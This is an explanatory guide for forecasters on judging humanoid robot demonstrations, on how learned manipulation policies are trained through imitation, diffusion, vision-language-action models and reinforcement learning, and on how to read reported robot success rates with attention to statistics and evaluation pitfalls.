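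In Global Times' *Chinese humanoid robot Tiangong breaks 100m record again with 8.86-second sprint*, the developer says that the robot is a model built for track events and that it navigates with a map, whereas earlier versions followed the lines on the track. If so, software was steering, but this is the developer's own account. SBS's *Faster than Usain Bolt* reports that, according to the technology company Huawei, a partner of the games, more than 40% of the events required full autonomy, which means many did not.

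The team also tuned the software for each distance. In Beijing News' *开赛两天连超人类纪录！解析天工Ultra如何竞速突围* (2026), the robot's lead engineer, Guo Yijie, says that the 100 metres required fast acceleration, while the 400 and 1,500 metres required speed in the bends. He describes running as a general movement ability and the high jump as imitation of a whole-body movement. This suggests that the robot learned its running gait by practising running fast, without copying a recorded sprinter.

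The Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Underway in Beijing* gives the 2025 time as 21.5 seconds. People's Daily reports that a Unitree robot crossed the line first in that final, but the rules multiplied Tiangong Ultra's time by 0.8 because it ran fully autonomously. If the 21.5 seconds includes that reduction, Tiangong Ultra took almost 27 seconds, and it improved more from 2025 than the headlines suggested.

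Competition rules that separate autonomous robots from remote-controlled ones are useful to a forecaster because teams must declare whether a person is steering. The Beijing half-marathon for humanoids in April 2026 had a category for each. Li, Tao and Chen (2026) report that the organisers multiplied the remote-controlled robots' times by 1.2, and that over 40% of teams used autonomous navigation, compared with almost none in 2025. The winner, an autonomous robot called Lightning from the phone maker Honor, finished in 50:26. According to Colombia One's *Born to Break Records*, a remote-controlled Lightning finished in 48:19, but the penalty raised its time to about 57:59.

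A spectator could not have told the two Lightnings apart by their stride. "Remote control" probably meant limited control here, since a person can steer a running robot but can't place its feet.

Tesla's Optimus bartenders relied much more on remote control at the launch of the company's Cybercab in October 2024. Understanding AI called it "pretty clear" that people were operating them, because the hardware was good enough for the job but the software wasn't. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told the audience, "Optimus is not a canned video. It's not walled off." His statements rule out a recording but not a human operator, though listeners may take them to rule out both.

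### What a viewer can check

It makes sense to look for a human operator first, because a robot controlled by a person can pass almost every other test. In Science Friday's *What's The Reality Behind The Humanoid Robot Hype?* (2025), the journalist James Vincent describes operators who wear a virtual reality headset and hold a controller in each hand. Someone with this equipment in the background strongly suggests that a person is controlling the robot, but the operator may be out of shot or in another building. A visible person with a handset may not be controlling the robot, since many teams keep someone ready to stop it in an emergency.

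At a live event, a visitor could ask the company to cut the robot's wireless link. A remotely controlled robot would stop or freeze, but so would a robot controlled by a learned policy that runs on a separate computer, as BeyondMimic's diffusion model did. A scripted robot would keep moving.

Giving the robot an unfamiliar object is the best way to check whether its movements are scripted. If an audience member hands over their own water bottle and the robot puts it on a shelf, nobody can have planned that exact movement. But a human operator could do this easily too. An object can also be new to the audience but very familiar to the robot. Physical Intelligence's robot had trained on many socks, so a video of it handling one more would be little evidence that it could handle other garments.

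Companies like to show people shoving their robots, which is a good test of balance. Vincent tried it on Apollo, a humanoid from Apptronik. The staff didn't let him kick it but gave him a broom handle with foam on the end. After a hard push to the chest, the robot staggered, swung its arms forward and recovered, and he was "awestruck" by how human it looked. The push showed that the robot had good balance control, which a TWIST-style robot under remote control would also have.

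Disturbing the task is more informative. If someone slides a glass 10 cm to the left just as the robot reaches for it, a scripted hand will close where the glass was. If the hand follows the glass, either a person is controlling the robot or the robot is using some kind of feedback from cameras. Once the viewer has also ruled out an operator, the robot must be responding to its surroundings by itself, at least for that glass.

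Cuts are easy to spot, and a cut in the middle of a task is suspicious because somebody may have reset the robot or removed a failure. An uncut video is better evidence, but the company still chose which take to publish. Vincent says that firms looking for investors show "only the highlights reel". An uncut video of a dance doesn't show what controls the robot, because a script can run the whole dance without a break.

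Viewers can check a video's playback speed by timing a falling object. An object takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, so if it takes about 0.23 seconds on screen, the video is running at double speed. Pouring water and people walking in the background give rougher clues. Speeding up a video hides how slow the robot is, which matters for any question with a time limit. It doesn't hide what controls the robot, since learned policies and remote operators can both be slow.

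The company's own statements are also evidence, though some reveal little. "AI-powered" may refer only to balance, and "autonomous" may mean that the robot steered itself along a route somebody had mapped. The useful statements answer one of the three questions directly, for example "no person controlled the arms during this video". A company that can say this has good reason to, so a viewer should suspect an operator if a long caption leaves it out. The omission means less in a short news report, because the journalist may not have asked. A published paper is better still. BeyondMimic, for example, reports awkward details such as the hand-switched controller and the outside equipment.

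### What the shows are good evidence of

Dances and races are still good evidence about hardware, balance and how much effort it takes to teach a robot a new movement.

The hardware has clearly improved. Besides the faster sprint, the best standing high jump at the games rose from about 96 cm in 2025 to 2.88 metres in 2026. Guo credits stronger, faster joints and more powerful motors. Even a scripted jump of that height requires powerful motors, and the same motors could lift boxes. Guo also says in Reuters' *After outrunning Bolt, China's robot champion races towards real-world work* that Omni, a smaller robot from the same developer, climbed from the first floor of the company's headquarters to the 17th in an internal test.

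Balance is useful even in a robot that has no judgement. With broader training, a policy that can follow a recorded dance can also follow a live operator, as in TWIST, or movements that another model generates. A robot that can keep its footing while its arms make unplanned movements is easier to use for housework and to operate remotely, and remote operation is one way companies collect examples for training manipulation.

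The computation needed to train a motion tracker has also fallen very quickly. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues) trained one large tracker to follow many different movements, using 128 graphics processors for seven days. In autumn 2026, *SuperMimic* beat its score after three hours on a single processor. That is 3 processor-hours against about 21,500, but the two projects used different chips, so the saving in money is smaller than the ratio suggests. A well-equipped university laboratory can now train a tracker that would once have needed a large company's computers, so a new acrobatic video from an unknown start-up is less surprising than it used to be.

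For the sample question about household tasks, these gains make it somewhat more likely that a robot will be able to carry a rubbish bag down the steps to an outdoor bin, but they should hardly change the estimate for washing a greasy pan.

Even the evidence about hardware covers only short bursts. The sprinters hit a padded barrier after the finish, some gave off sparks, and staff carried almost all of them away on stretchers. The OmniXtreme team went through dozens of G1s. Guo says his next aim is to turn high performance into high reliability, and that the AI for complex tasks will take longer. A gala routine is also too short to reveal the limits that heat imposes. A robotics analyst cited by Understanding AI says a G1 can now work for five to 15 minutes before it must stop for ten minutes.

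## How learned manipulation policies are trained

Folding a towel is a good skill to follow through training, because a script can't do it and *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the amount of practice and the success rate for each stage. The team, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and several other institutes, put two robot arms at a table and started each trial with a crumpled towel. A trial succeeded only if the arms lifted the towel, flattened it and made two neat folds.

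The policy takes as input 1,024 points in space, which give the rough shape of whatever is on the table, and the positions of the arms' joints and grippers. It outputs 16 numbers. For each arm, seven numbers set the hand's target position and orientation, and an eighth sets how far the gripper opens. Training has to produce a neural network whose outputs make the arms fold a towel.

### Recording the demonstrations

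The first step is teleoperation. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely copied system built for under $20,000. The operator moves two small robot arms by hand, and two larger arms copy the movement of every joint. A computer saves the joint positions and the images from four webcams 50 times a second.

At each moment, the computer saves the position of the operator's small arms as the "action", not the position the large arms reached. If the operator presses down on a table, the large arm can't go as far as the small one, and the gap between them determines how hard the large arm presses. Recording only the large arms' positions would lose the information about force.

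Zhao and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations for most of their tasks. These contained 10 or 20 minutes of movement per task and took up to an hour to record, including resets and mistakes. Lei and colleagues recorded 400 demonstrations for the towel task in five hours. *ALOHA 2* (2024) describes a fleet of improved stations that can collect thousands of demonstrations a day. Staff photographed steering a company's robots could therefore be faking autonomy or recording data to train it.

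### The imitation loss and compounding errors

Imitation learning trains the network to output what the operator did. The measure of how badly it does so is the loss, which in its simplest form is:

> loss = average of (predicted action − demonstrated action)²

If the operator's hand went to 30 cm and the network's output is 31 cm, the error for that moment is 1 cm. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers in small steps to reduce the average error over all the recorded moments. Fifty demonstrations of 8 to 14 seconds give between 20,000 and 35,000 moments. Zhao and colleagues used the absolute difference rather than its square because it gave more precise movements.

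The loss measures how closely the robot copies the operator, not how many towels it folds. A 1 cm error adds the same amount to the loss whether the hand is moving over the table, where the error does no harm, or reaching for the corner of the towel, where it can make the fingers miss the cloth.

A second problem appears when the robot starts to act on its own predictions. Unlike an error in labeling photographs, a robot's mistake changes what its cameras see next. Suppose it grips the towel 2 cm in from the corner, so that the cloth hangs at a slight angle that appears in none of the recordings. The network is less accurate on unfamiliar inputs, so the next movement is further off, and the cloth ends up in a state that no operator produced. Roboticists call this compounding error.

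If each decision has a 0.2% chance of leading somewhere the robot can't recover from, and the robot makes 50 decisions a second for 10 seconds, its chance of finishing the task is 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 37%. Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern when their robot tried to thread a cable tie through its own loop. Of all attempts, 92% got as far as picking up the tie, 40% got as far as grasping the other end, and 20% succeeded.

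One remedy is to let the robot make mistakes and have a person demonstrate how to recover. Zhao and colleagues considered this too slow and awkward with their equipment, so they looked for a way to reduce the number of decisions the robot makes.

### Predicting several actions at once

"Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware" describes a network that outputs a sequence of actions, called a chunk, for each set of camera images. With chunks of 100 actions, the network makes five predictions in a 10-second task instead of 500. In simulated tests, the average success rate was 1% with single actions and 44% with chunks of 100.

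Chunks also help with pauses. An operator often stops for a moment before gripping the cloth, and the camera images look the same at the beginning and end of the pause. A network that outputs one action at a time can learn to keep the robot still in response to those images, and then the robot never moves again. A long enough chunk includes the movement that follows the pause.

Long chunks make the robot slower to react. A hundred actions take two seconds, and the robot would not respond if someone moved the towel in that time. Success fell slightly with chunks of 200 or 400, partly for this reason. Most teams now compromise by having the network make a new prediction before the chunk ends. Zhao and colleagues did this at every step and averaged the overlapping chunks, while other teams carry out only the first part of each chunk.

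This affects the test in which someone slides an object away just as a robot reaches for it. A robot that keeps reaching for the original spot for half a second and then corrects itself is probably running a learned policy that outputs actions in chunks.

### When two actions are equally good

Operators don't all fold a towel the same way. Suppose half of them start with a corner 20 cm to the left of centre and the other half with one 20 cm to the right. A network that always predicts the left corner is exactly right half the time and 40 cm off the other half, so its average squared error is 800 cm². A network that predicts the middle is always 20 cm off, so its average squared error is 400 cm². Training to minimise squared error therefore favours the middle, where there is no corner to pick up. The paper *Hyper-DP3* (2026) notes that this kind of averaging can make movements unsafe as well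 as poor. If some operators steer the arm to the left of a glass and others to the right, the average path runs into the glass.

Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, dealt with this by using a diffusion model, the kind of network that BeyondMimic uses to generate movements. During training, the computer takes a demonstrated sequence of actions, adds random noise to it, and asks the network to work out what noise it added:

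> loss = average of (added noise − predicted noise)²

To control the robot, the computer starts with a random sequence of actions and uses the network to remove the noise in steps. If the robot could go either left or right, the random start determines which way it goes, and each step moves the sequence closer to one of those options rather than to their average. Chi and colleagues report an average improvement of 46.9% over the best earlier methods across 15 tasks.

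Flow matching is similar to diffusion. The network learns to predict the change that turns random noise into a demonstrated action. If the operators always moved the hand to 10 cm and the random start is 2 cm, the right output is 8 cm, and adding a tenth of that in each of ten steps gives 10 cm. Both methods run the network several times for each chunk, which may be too slow for a fast task.

Lei and colleagues trained two diffusion policies on the 400 towel demonstrations. The policy that received ordinary camera images folded the towel in 23 of 50 trials, and the one that received the points in space folded it in 34. Five hours of expert demonstrations are therefore enough for a convincing video, but a policy that fails about a third of the time is not reliable enough for a commercial laundry.

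### Starting from a vision-language model

The towel policy learned only from its 400 recordings, so it could not use an instruction such as "fold the blue one". A vision-language-action model starts from a network already trained on images and text from the web, of the type that can answer questions about a photograph.

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes the first of Physical Intelligence's models. The team started with PaliGemma, an open-source vision-language model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), partly because it is small enough to run in real time. Such a model outputs only words, as Physical Intelligence points out, but an arm needs precise movements, so the team added a second network of 300 million parameters, called the action expert, which produces the movements by flow matching. At each decision, the model receives two or three camera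 images, an instruction in words and the robot's joint angles, and outputs a chunk of 50 actions.

The team then trained the model on robot data in two phases. In the first, the model imitated about 10,000 hours of demonstrations from seven types of robot doing 68 tasks, plus a public collection from 22 robots. In the second, the team fine-tuned it on carefully selected demonstrations of the task it was to perform, such as taking laundry out of a dryer and folding it. According to Black and colleagues, a model trained only on the best demonstrations doesn't learn how to recover from mistakes, because those demonstrations contain hardly any. The larger, messier collection contains plenty of recoveries, but a robot trained only on it would be slow and clumsy.

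The training objective in both phases is still imitation. A model like this learns what a towel is from web data, which helps it find the right object, but it learns how cloth behaves in a gripper from robot recordings.

Its successor, described in *π0.5* by Black, Brown and colleagues, can also plan. The model first writes the next step in words, such as "pick up the pillow", and then produces a chunk of actions for that step. The same network does both, and the actions depend on the written step and the camera images rather than on the original command to clean the bedroom. To teach it good steps, people directed a robot through chores by choosing one spoken-style command after another, in effect teleoperating it with language.

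The most relevant data for π0.5 were about 400 hours of household work by mobile robots in roughly 100 homes. These supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other robots, including stationary arms, and from web data such as captioned photographs. The idea is that a robot can learn what a kitchen looks like, and how to grip a plate, from sources that are cheaper than operating a robot in someone's home. Researchers can check whether this works by testing the robot in new homes.

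By April 2026, this approach had gone further. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the newer model is as good at many dexterous tasks as models fine-tuned for each one, and it folded laundry on a robot for which the company had no laundry data. Other robots had presumably supplied laundry data, so the model carried a known skill over to a new body. When a company says "no training data", it may mean none for the task, the robot, the place, or the particular combination. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the company credits the training recipe more than the network's design.

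Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has also offered its models as a service, which lets customers upload recordings and fine-tune a model for their own robots. A small company can therefore show a towel-folding robot without solving any of the hard parts itself. A forecaster who sees such videos from ten start-ups may be seeing fine-tuned versions of the same model.

### Helix 02's three layers

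π0 and π0.5 control arms that are fixed in place or mounted on wheels. A humanoid at a laundry table also has to stay upright when it leans forward with a wet towel in its hands. Figure's Helix 02 divides this work among its slow, fast and fastest layers, which the company calls System 2, System 1 and System 0.

When System 2 receives an instruction such as "Carry the bowls to the counter", it outputs a list of numbers that represents the current goal. π0.5 instead outputs its intermediate steps in plain words, which an engineer can read and check.

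System 1 turns that goal into joint targets for the whole body, including the individual fingers. It uses the robot's head cameras, palm cameras that can see objects the hand blocks from the head cameras, and fingertip sensors that Figure says can detect a force of three grams.

System 0, which keeps the robot upright, is a small network of 10 million parameters. The company trained it to track over 1,000 hours of human movement in more than 200,000 parallel simulations.

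The division makes sense because the layers must respond at different speeds. A robot can take a second to decide which towel comes next, but it may fall if it takes a second to respond to a slip. The division also lets each layer learn from the data that suit it. The robot can learn balance from simulation and recorded human movement, neither of which requires a physical robot, but it needs examples of handling dishes to learn that task.

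Older humanoids walked, stopped, steadied themselves and then reached, using a separate program for each action. Figure's robot closes a drawer with its hip when its hands are full, which shows that the layers work together. Figure reports a sequence of 61 actions in the dishwasher video but no success rate, so the video is evidence that the design can work for four minutes but doesn't show that it usually does.

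### Practice with a reward

An imitation policy can't get much better than its teacher, and people who teach by remote control are slow and cautious because they must cope with delay and limited feedback. Reinforcement learning lets the robot improve through trial and error. In Lei and colleagues' project, a person watched each attempt to fold a towel and pressed a key if it succeeded. Success earned a reward of 1, with small deductions for taking a long time and for jerky movements.

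A robot that began with random movements would almost never fold a towel, so it would rarely earn the reward it needs to learn from. It might also break something. The team therefore began with the imitation policy, which already succeeded two times in three.

In the second stage, the computer stored all of the robot's attempts, including failures. Another network learned from these attempts to estimate how likely each situation is to lead to success. Suppose holding the towel by one corner leads to success 60% of the time, and reaching for the corner next to it raises this to 80%. The difference, 20 percentage points, is the advantage of that action. Training makes the robot more likely to take actions with a positive advantage and less likely to take others.

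The estimates are unreliable for movements the robot has rarely tried, and a policy that relies on them too heavily can collapse. Lei and colleagues limited how far each update could change the policy. They also trained a model to predict the results of the robot's actions, and accepted an update only if the predicted score rose by at least 5%. After each round they collected new attempts with the improved policy, added them to the store and trained again.

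The last stage was a short period of learning on the real robot, meant to remove the rare remaining failures. Each update used fresh attempts by the current policy.

| Stage of towel training | Practice | Time | Successes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating an operator | 400 demonstrations | 5 hours | 34 of 50 |
| Learning from stored attempts | 896 attempts | 11 hours | 47 of 50 |
| Learning on the robot | 654 attempts | 8.5 hours | 50 of 50 |

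The results were similar on the other tasks, which included pouring nuts from a cup, unscrewing a nut from a bolt and folding a cardboard box. Across all eight tasks, the average success rate rose from 67.8% after imitation to 91.8% after the second stage and 100% after the third. All 1,000 trials in the final tests succeeded. Of these, 300 were on the towel task, including 250 with a faster version of the policy that produces its actions in one step instead of ten. The team never used the faster version to remove the squeezed orange from a juicer because its movements there were too jerky to be safe.

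The robots also became quicker. The final towel policy took 312 steps to complete a successful fold, compared with 390 for the imitation policy that used camera images. In a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a slot, it succeeded 20 times in the time the expert who recorded its demonstrations took to succeed 17 times.

The most useful number for a forecaster is the total of 24.5 hours for the towel. A team that can keep the task fixed, choose its own table and reset the towel after every attempt can go from nothing to near-perfect reliability in about three eight-hour days of robot time. A company that reports 99% success on one task at one workbench has done solid engineering, but the result is no longer surprising and shouldn't change a forecast about general-purpose robots by much. Few companies could have reported it in 2023, when 80% or 90% success on a single delicate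 task was notable.

### Practice in simulation

Every attempt in the RL-100 project needed a real robot and a person to watch it. In a simulation, a robot can practise much faster without breaking anything, and no one has to reset the objects between attempts. Roboticists have trained robots to walk and dance this way for years. Handling objects is harder to simulate because the software has to model how things slide, press and catch on each other, and a simulated kitchen has to look enough like what the robot's cameras will see in a real one.

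In *FetchMan*, Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk up to a bowl and pick it up, using no real-world data. They drew over 150,000 indoor scenes from MolmoSpaces, an open collection of computer-generated rooms. In each scene, a scripted controller made a simulated robot walk to the bowl and grasp it. The controller was reliable because it had information that no real robot has, such as the bowl's exact position. The team discarded failed attempts and kept the rest as demonstrations.

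They also varied the colours and textures of the rooms, the lighting, the height of the table and the exact placement and lens of the cameras. If the training kitchens vary enough, a real kitchen should fall within the range they cover.

This produced about 650 hours of robot experience in about 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. In less than a month at that rate, one processor could match the 10,000 hours used to train π0, though with one simple task instead of 68.

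The imitation policy succeeded in 40% of simulated tests after 5,000 demonstrations and in 67% after 50,000, but it did no better after 150,000. Rayyan and colleagues attribute this plateau to the script that produced the demonstrations. The script used information the policy didn't have to decide when to switch from walking to reaching. The policy had only camera images and the robot's joint positions, so it couldn't tell when to switch and often reached for the bowl from too far away.

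Reinforcement learning fixed much of this. The computer put the robot in exactly the same starting position eight times and let it try with small random differences. If three of the eight attempts succeeded, training made the actions in those three more likely and those in the other five less likely. If all eight succeeded or all eight failed, the computer discarded the group because there was nothing to compare. This method is only practical in simulation, because nobody can drop a real towel into exactly the same heap eight times.

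Simulated success rose from 67% to 83%. The same method barely improved the policy trained on only 5,000 demonstrations, which peaked at 42%. As with the towel, reinforcement learning needs a policy that already succeeds fairly often.

On the real robot, in rooms it had never been in, the final policy succeeded in 22 of 30 trials (73.3%), compared with 17 of 30 before reinforcement learning. That is a good result for a robot that had never touched a real bowl. The towel robot was much more reliable, with 250 successes in a row, but it did that at one table, while this robot was tested in many rooms.

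Policies that succeed in simulation can fail on a real robot, so simulated scores need to be checked with real tests. Rayyan and colleagues trained two variants of a policy, one with a different image-processing network and one with a different way of expressing the arm's movements. The variants succeeded in 42% and 45% of simulated tests, but neither completed the full task on the real robot in ten tries.

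The skill is narrow. The real-world success rate was measured on bowls, and in training the bowl was always in view from the starting position, so the robot never had to look for it. A version trained on many kinds of object succeeded 62% of the time in simulation and was noticeably less robust in the real world. SONIC, the large motion tracker, controls the legs. The policy can steer SONIC but not change it, so the robot can't widen its stance to reach further or brace itself against a heavy load.

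A towel would be even harder, because the simulation would have to model the folds and the friction between layers of cloth accurately. If researchers manage this for cloth, liquids and sticky materials, simulation could replace much of the human labour in robot training, and household skills might improve as fast as robot dancing did. Real-world results on these materials from policies trained only in simulation would be a useful sign for forecasters.

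### One table, one towel

Lei and colleagues' towel-folding robot clearly responds to its surroundings, since it still succeeded in 90% of trials when somebody pulled on the towel partway through. But it achieved its 100% success rate under narrow conditions. The towel always started within a 42 by 40 cm area in the middle of the table, and the two corners the arms needed to pick up were always visible. The success rate fell to 80% with a towel of a different shape. With a towel of a different material, it returned to 100% after one to three hours of further training. In the pouring task, the robot succeeded only 60% of the time with a new container, even after extra training.

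The team also put its juice-making robot in a shopping mall, where it served customers for about seven hours without a failure. This shows that the robot can work for a long time without its developers correcting it, but it is weaker evidence that the robot can cope with new places. The software crops the robot's view before passing it to the policy, which probably removed most of the mall, and the orange halves start within a 29 by 20 cm area of a tray. To press the juicer's lever, the robot replays a movement that somebody recorded by guiding its arm, instead of using a learned policy.

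To judge a near-perfect skill, it helps to know the training conditions: where the object could start, which other objects the team tried, what stayed fixed to the table, and whether anyone trained the robot further at the place where it performed. A good paper includes most of these details, often in an appendix, but promotional videos rarely include any.

The sample question's test of ten household tasks in 20 homes would be very hard to pass with RL-100's method alone. The method took an average of 14 hours per task, so repeating it for each task in each home would take 2,800 hours, and the question forbids training in the test homes anyway. The training of a broad model such as π0.5 covers many homes but includes no stage that rewards success. A robot that passes will probably need both broad training and reinforcement learning, and companies are already combining them. In March 2026,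 Physical Intelligence published a method for adding quick reinforcement learning on the robot to its vision-language-action models, for tasks that need precision.

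## Reading a reported success rate

A success rate is the number of trials the testers counted as successes divided by the number they chose to include. Lei and colleagues' towel robot scored 50 out of 50, or 100%. A company could get 100% from three trials, or from 60 trials by leaving out the ten that failed.

### How much depends on luck

A robot that succeeds in 80% of attempts over the long run has an 11% chance of a perfect score in ten trials and a 12% chance of six successes or fewer. A reader who sees only the score has to estimate the range of long-run rates that could plausibly have produced it, called a confidence interval. A 95% interval comes from a method whose ranges contain the long-run rate about 95% of the time.

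A good method for counting successes is the Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927. For k successes in n trials, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, it runs from centre − margin to centre + margin:

> centre = (p + z²/(2n)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)
>
> margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) reports that one policy succeeded in 37 of 40 trials, or 92.5%. Here z²/n is 3.84/40, or 0.096, so the centre is (0.925 + 0.048)/1.096, or 0.888. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.00173 + 0.00060)/1.096, or 0.086. The interval therefore runs from about 80% to 97%, which corresponds to failure rates from one in five to about one in 40. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would put the upper end at 101%.

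By the rule of three, if a robot succeeds in all n trials, a failure rate of up to about 3/n is still plausible. A robot that fails at a rate f has a (1 − f)ⁿ chance of getting through n trials without a failure, which drops to about 5% when f is 3/n. A failure rate of up to 6% is therefore plausible for the towel robot, which succeeded in all 50 trials, and up to 1.2% for the faster version, which succeeded 250 times in a row. It takes 300 trials without a failure to show that a robot fails less than 1% of the time. Even 1% may be too much in a home, since a robot that handled 30 dishes a day and dropped 1% of them would drop about two a week.

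Comparing two policies takes more trials than measuring one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, estimates that distinguishing a policy with a 60% success rate from one with a 70% rate takes about 356 trials of each, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. Few robot studies run nearly that many. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, looked at 13 well-known robot papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that they typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none gave confidence intervals. *RoboLab* (2026) reports that the margin of error with ten trials is about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%.

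Cowling measured the noise in success rates by testing the same trained policies twice on the same ten arrangements of objects. The two scores differed by an average of two successes out of ten. One policy scored 7 out of 10, and then 2 out of 10 six days later.

All these formulas assume that the trials are independent, meaning one result doesn't affect the next. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated industrial tasks, the robot does one job after another without a reset, so a part dropped early could spoil several later jobs. Fifty jobs in one run then give much less information than 50 separate trials. Trials in the same home aren't fully independent either.

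The sample question requires 180 successes in 200 trials. If the trials are independent, a robot with a true success rate of 90% would pass a little more than half the time, and one with a true rate of 93% would pass about 96% of the time. A company that wants to be confident of passing therefore needs a robot with a true rate somewhat above 90%.

### One task with 12 to 200 demonstrations

The 37 out of 40 comes from an experiment with an SO-101, a small arm that costs a few hundred dollars in parts. One person remotely controlled it to record 225 demonstrations of a single task, putting a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red balls. Cowling set 25 aside and arranged the rest into sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200, each containing all the smaller ones. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on each set, repeating the training with different random choices, and tested them on ten fixed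 arrangements of the balls with a 30-second limit. The tests came to 1,340 scored trials over 17 days.

Two of the policies, ACT and a diffusion policy, learned the task from scratch. ACT is a network that Zhao and colleagues designed to predict chunks of actions. The other two policies, SmolVLA and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, are vision-language-action models that had already trained on data from other robots.

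| Demonstrations | ACT | π0.5 | SmolVLA | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
| 25 | 11 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 6 of 20 |
| 50 | 18 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 25 of 50 |
| 100 | 37 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 6 of 30 |
| 200 | 35 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 12 of 30 |

The best method depends on the amount of data. π0.5 was 43 points ahead of ACT with 25 demonstrations but 18 points behind with 100. Either an advocate or a sceptic of pretrained models could therefore support their view with accurate numbers by publishing only one of these results.

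The evidence is stronger at 12 and 25 demonstrations, where π0.5's lead is far too large to be luck. If ACT and π0.5 were equally good, a gap as large as the one Cowling found would still turn up about 7% of the time at 100 demonstrations and about 16% at 200. So the experiment shows that pretraining helps a great deal when data is scarce, but not which method is better when data is plentiful.

It also does not show whether more data stopped helping. Each policy trained for a fixed number of steps, so with 200 demonstrations it trained on each recorded moment about one-seventeenth as often as with 12. π0.5 went through the full set only about twice, and longer training might have improved it. Cowling also used dimmer light to test π0.5 than to test ACT.

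Cowling's method of fine-tuning π0.5 affected the success rate even more than the number of demonstrations did. The first recipe adjusted only 0.07% of the model's parameters, and the resulting policies succeeded in 4 of 110 trials. The second recipe, shown in the table, trained about 17% of the parameters, and its policies succeeded in 130 of 200 trials. Anyone who had stopped at the first recipe could have published a comparison in which almost any method beat π0.5. So when a company reports that its robot beats a well-known model, readers should check how the company trained that model.

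### Picking the winner after the test

Cowling found the better recipe by training several variants on 100 demonstrations and testing them on the robot. The best one scored 9 out of 10. For the main experiment, Cowling trained new models with the same recipe and data. One of them was tested twice and scored 6 out of 10, then 8 out of 10.

Some drop like this is normal. Suppose a team trains ten policies that all have a true success rate of 70%, and tests each one ten times. There is about an 80% chance that at least one of them scores 90% or more. If the team reports only the best score, the result is real but overstates how good the policy is. The team can avoid this by testing the best-scoring policy again and reporting only the new trials. Cowling excluded the score of 9 out of 10 from the main results. In the simulated part of *Mulligan* (2026), a project on robot data collection, the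 researchers decided before training which version of each policy to test.

### Who judges the trials

The person who scored Cowling's trials had also recorded the demonstrations and knew which policy was running. Cowling later compared the score sheet with the recordings from the arm's joints and cameras. The two differed in 27 of the 1,340 trials, and correcting the scores lowered the number of successes from 473 to 463. In four trials scored as successes, the arm had never moved. Many of the errors were slips, such as results entered one row too low. But recordings can't correct every kind of bias. An operator could place the ball slightly more carefully for a favourite policy without noticing.

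Blind testing prevents bias that comes from the operator knowing which policy is running. In Arkhangelskiy's tests, software chose at random which policy ran next, and the operator didn't know which one it was. Random ordering also protects against changes in the room. Arkhangelskiy found that moving a camera and a container from the same side to opposite sides changed one policy's completion rate by 22 points, which was more than the difference between the two best policies. If a team tests its rival's policy on Monday and its own on Thursday, a similar change between the two days could decide the result.

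The *Mulligan* team kept the list of which policy ran in each trial sealed until the session was over. It also published a video of every trial, which few companies do, so that outsiders could check the scoring.

### What counts as a success

A time limit turns slow successes into failures. Arkhangelskiy had four policies move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. Nvidia's GR00T moved 51% of the items within 30 seconds, ahead of π0.5 with 47% and ACT with 44%. π0.5 was narrowly ahead on average speed relative to a person operating the same arm remotely, and ACT was the most likely to beat the person's time on a single item. So the top policy depended on the measure. Even the best took about seven times as long as the person.

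Partial credit, which counts the parts of a task that a robot finished, also raises the score. On Holson's chores, it takes Physical Intelligence from 52% to 72%. Partial credit helps researchers measure progress on tasks that no robot can finish yet, but it can overstate how useful a robot is to a customer, for example when the robot washes a pan and then drops it.

Human help, such as nudging a towel back into reach or restarting a stopped robot, can turn a failure into a success if the rules allow it. Arkhangelskiy's operator could intervene only to stop the robot for safety, and each stop counted as a failure. The operator stopped 19% of the runs with SmolVLA.

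Missing trials are the hardest problem to notice. In Cowling's experiment, SmolVLA's arm never started to move in 94 of 200 trials. Excluding these as technical faults would raise its success rate from 28% to 53%, but the policy itself probably caused them. The person recording the demonstrations typically waited 2.8 seconds before moving, and SmolVLA may have copied the wait. The diffusion policy did copy it, and failed to start in 106 of 110 trials. After Cowling cut the waiting time out of the recordings, it failed to start in 15 of 150. (The table shows this later version.) The diffusion policy's chunks covered only 1.6 seconds, less than the typical wait, which may be why they didn't prevent the freezing. However, π0.5 predicted chunks of about the same length and never froze, so this explanation is incomplete.

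### The Toyota Research Institute comparison

Cowling's experiment had one task and one arm. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes a much larger comparison, in which Toyota Research Institute tested whether training on many tasks makes a robot better at each one. The team trained a diffusion policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, covering more than 500 tasks of its own as well as public data, and then fine-tuned it on one task at a time. It compared the result with a specialist policy trained only on demonstrations of that task. Both policies had the same design, so any difference had to come from the training.

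The team tested the policies in about 1,800 trials on real two-armed robots and over 47,000 in simulation. In the real trials, it ran every policy once, in random order, from the same arrangement of objects before moving on to the next arrangement. To put the objects back, the evaluator laid a stored picture over the live camera image and moved the objects until the two matched. The evaluators didn't know which policy was running. Each policy got 50 real or 200 simulated trials per task and condition.

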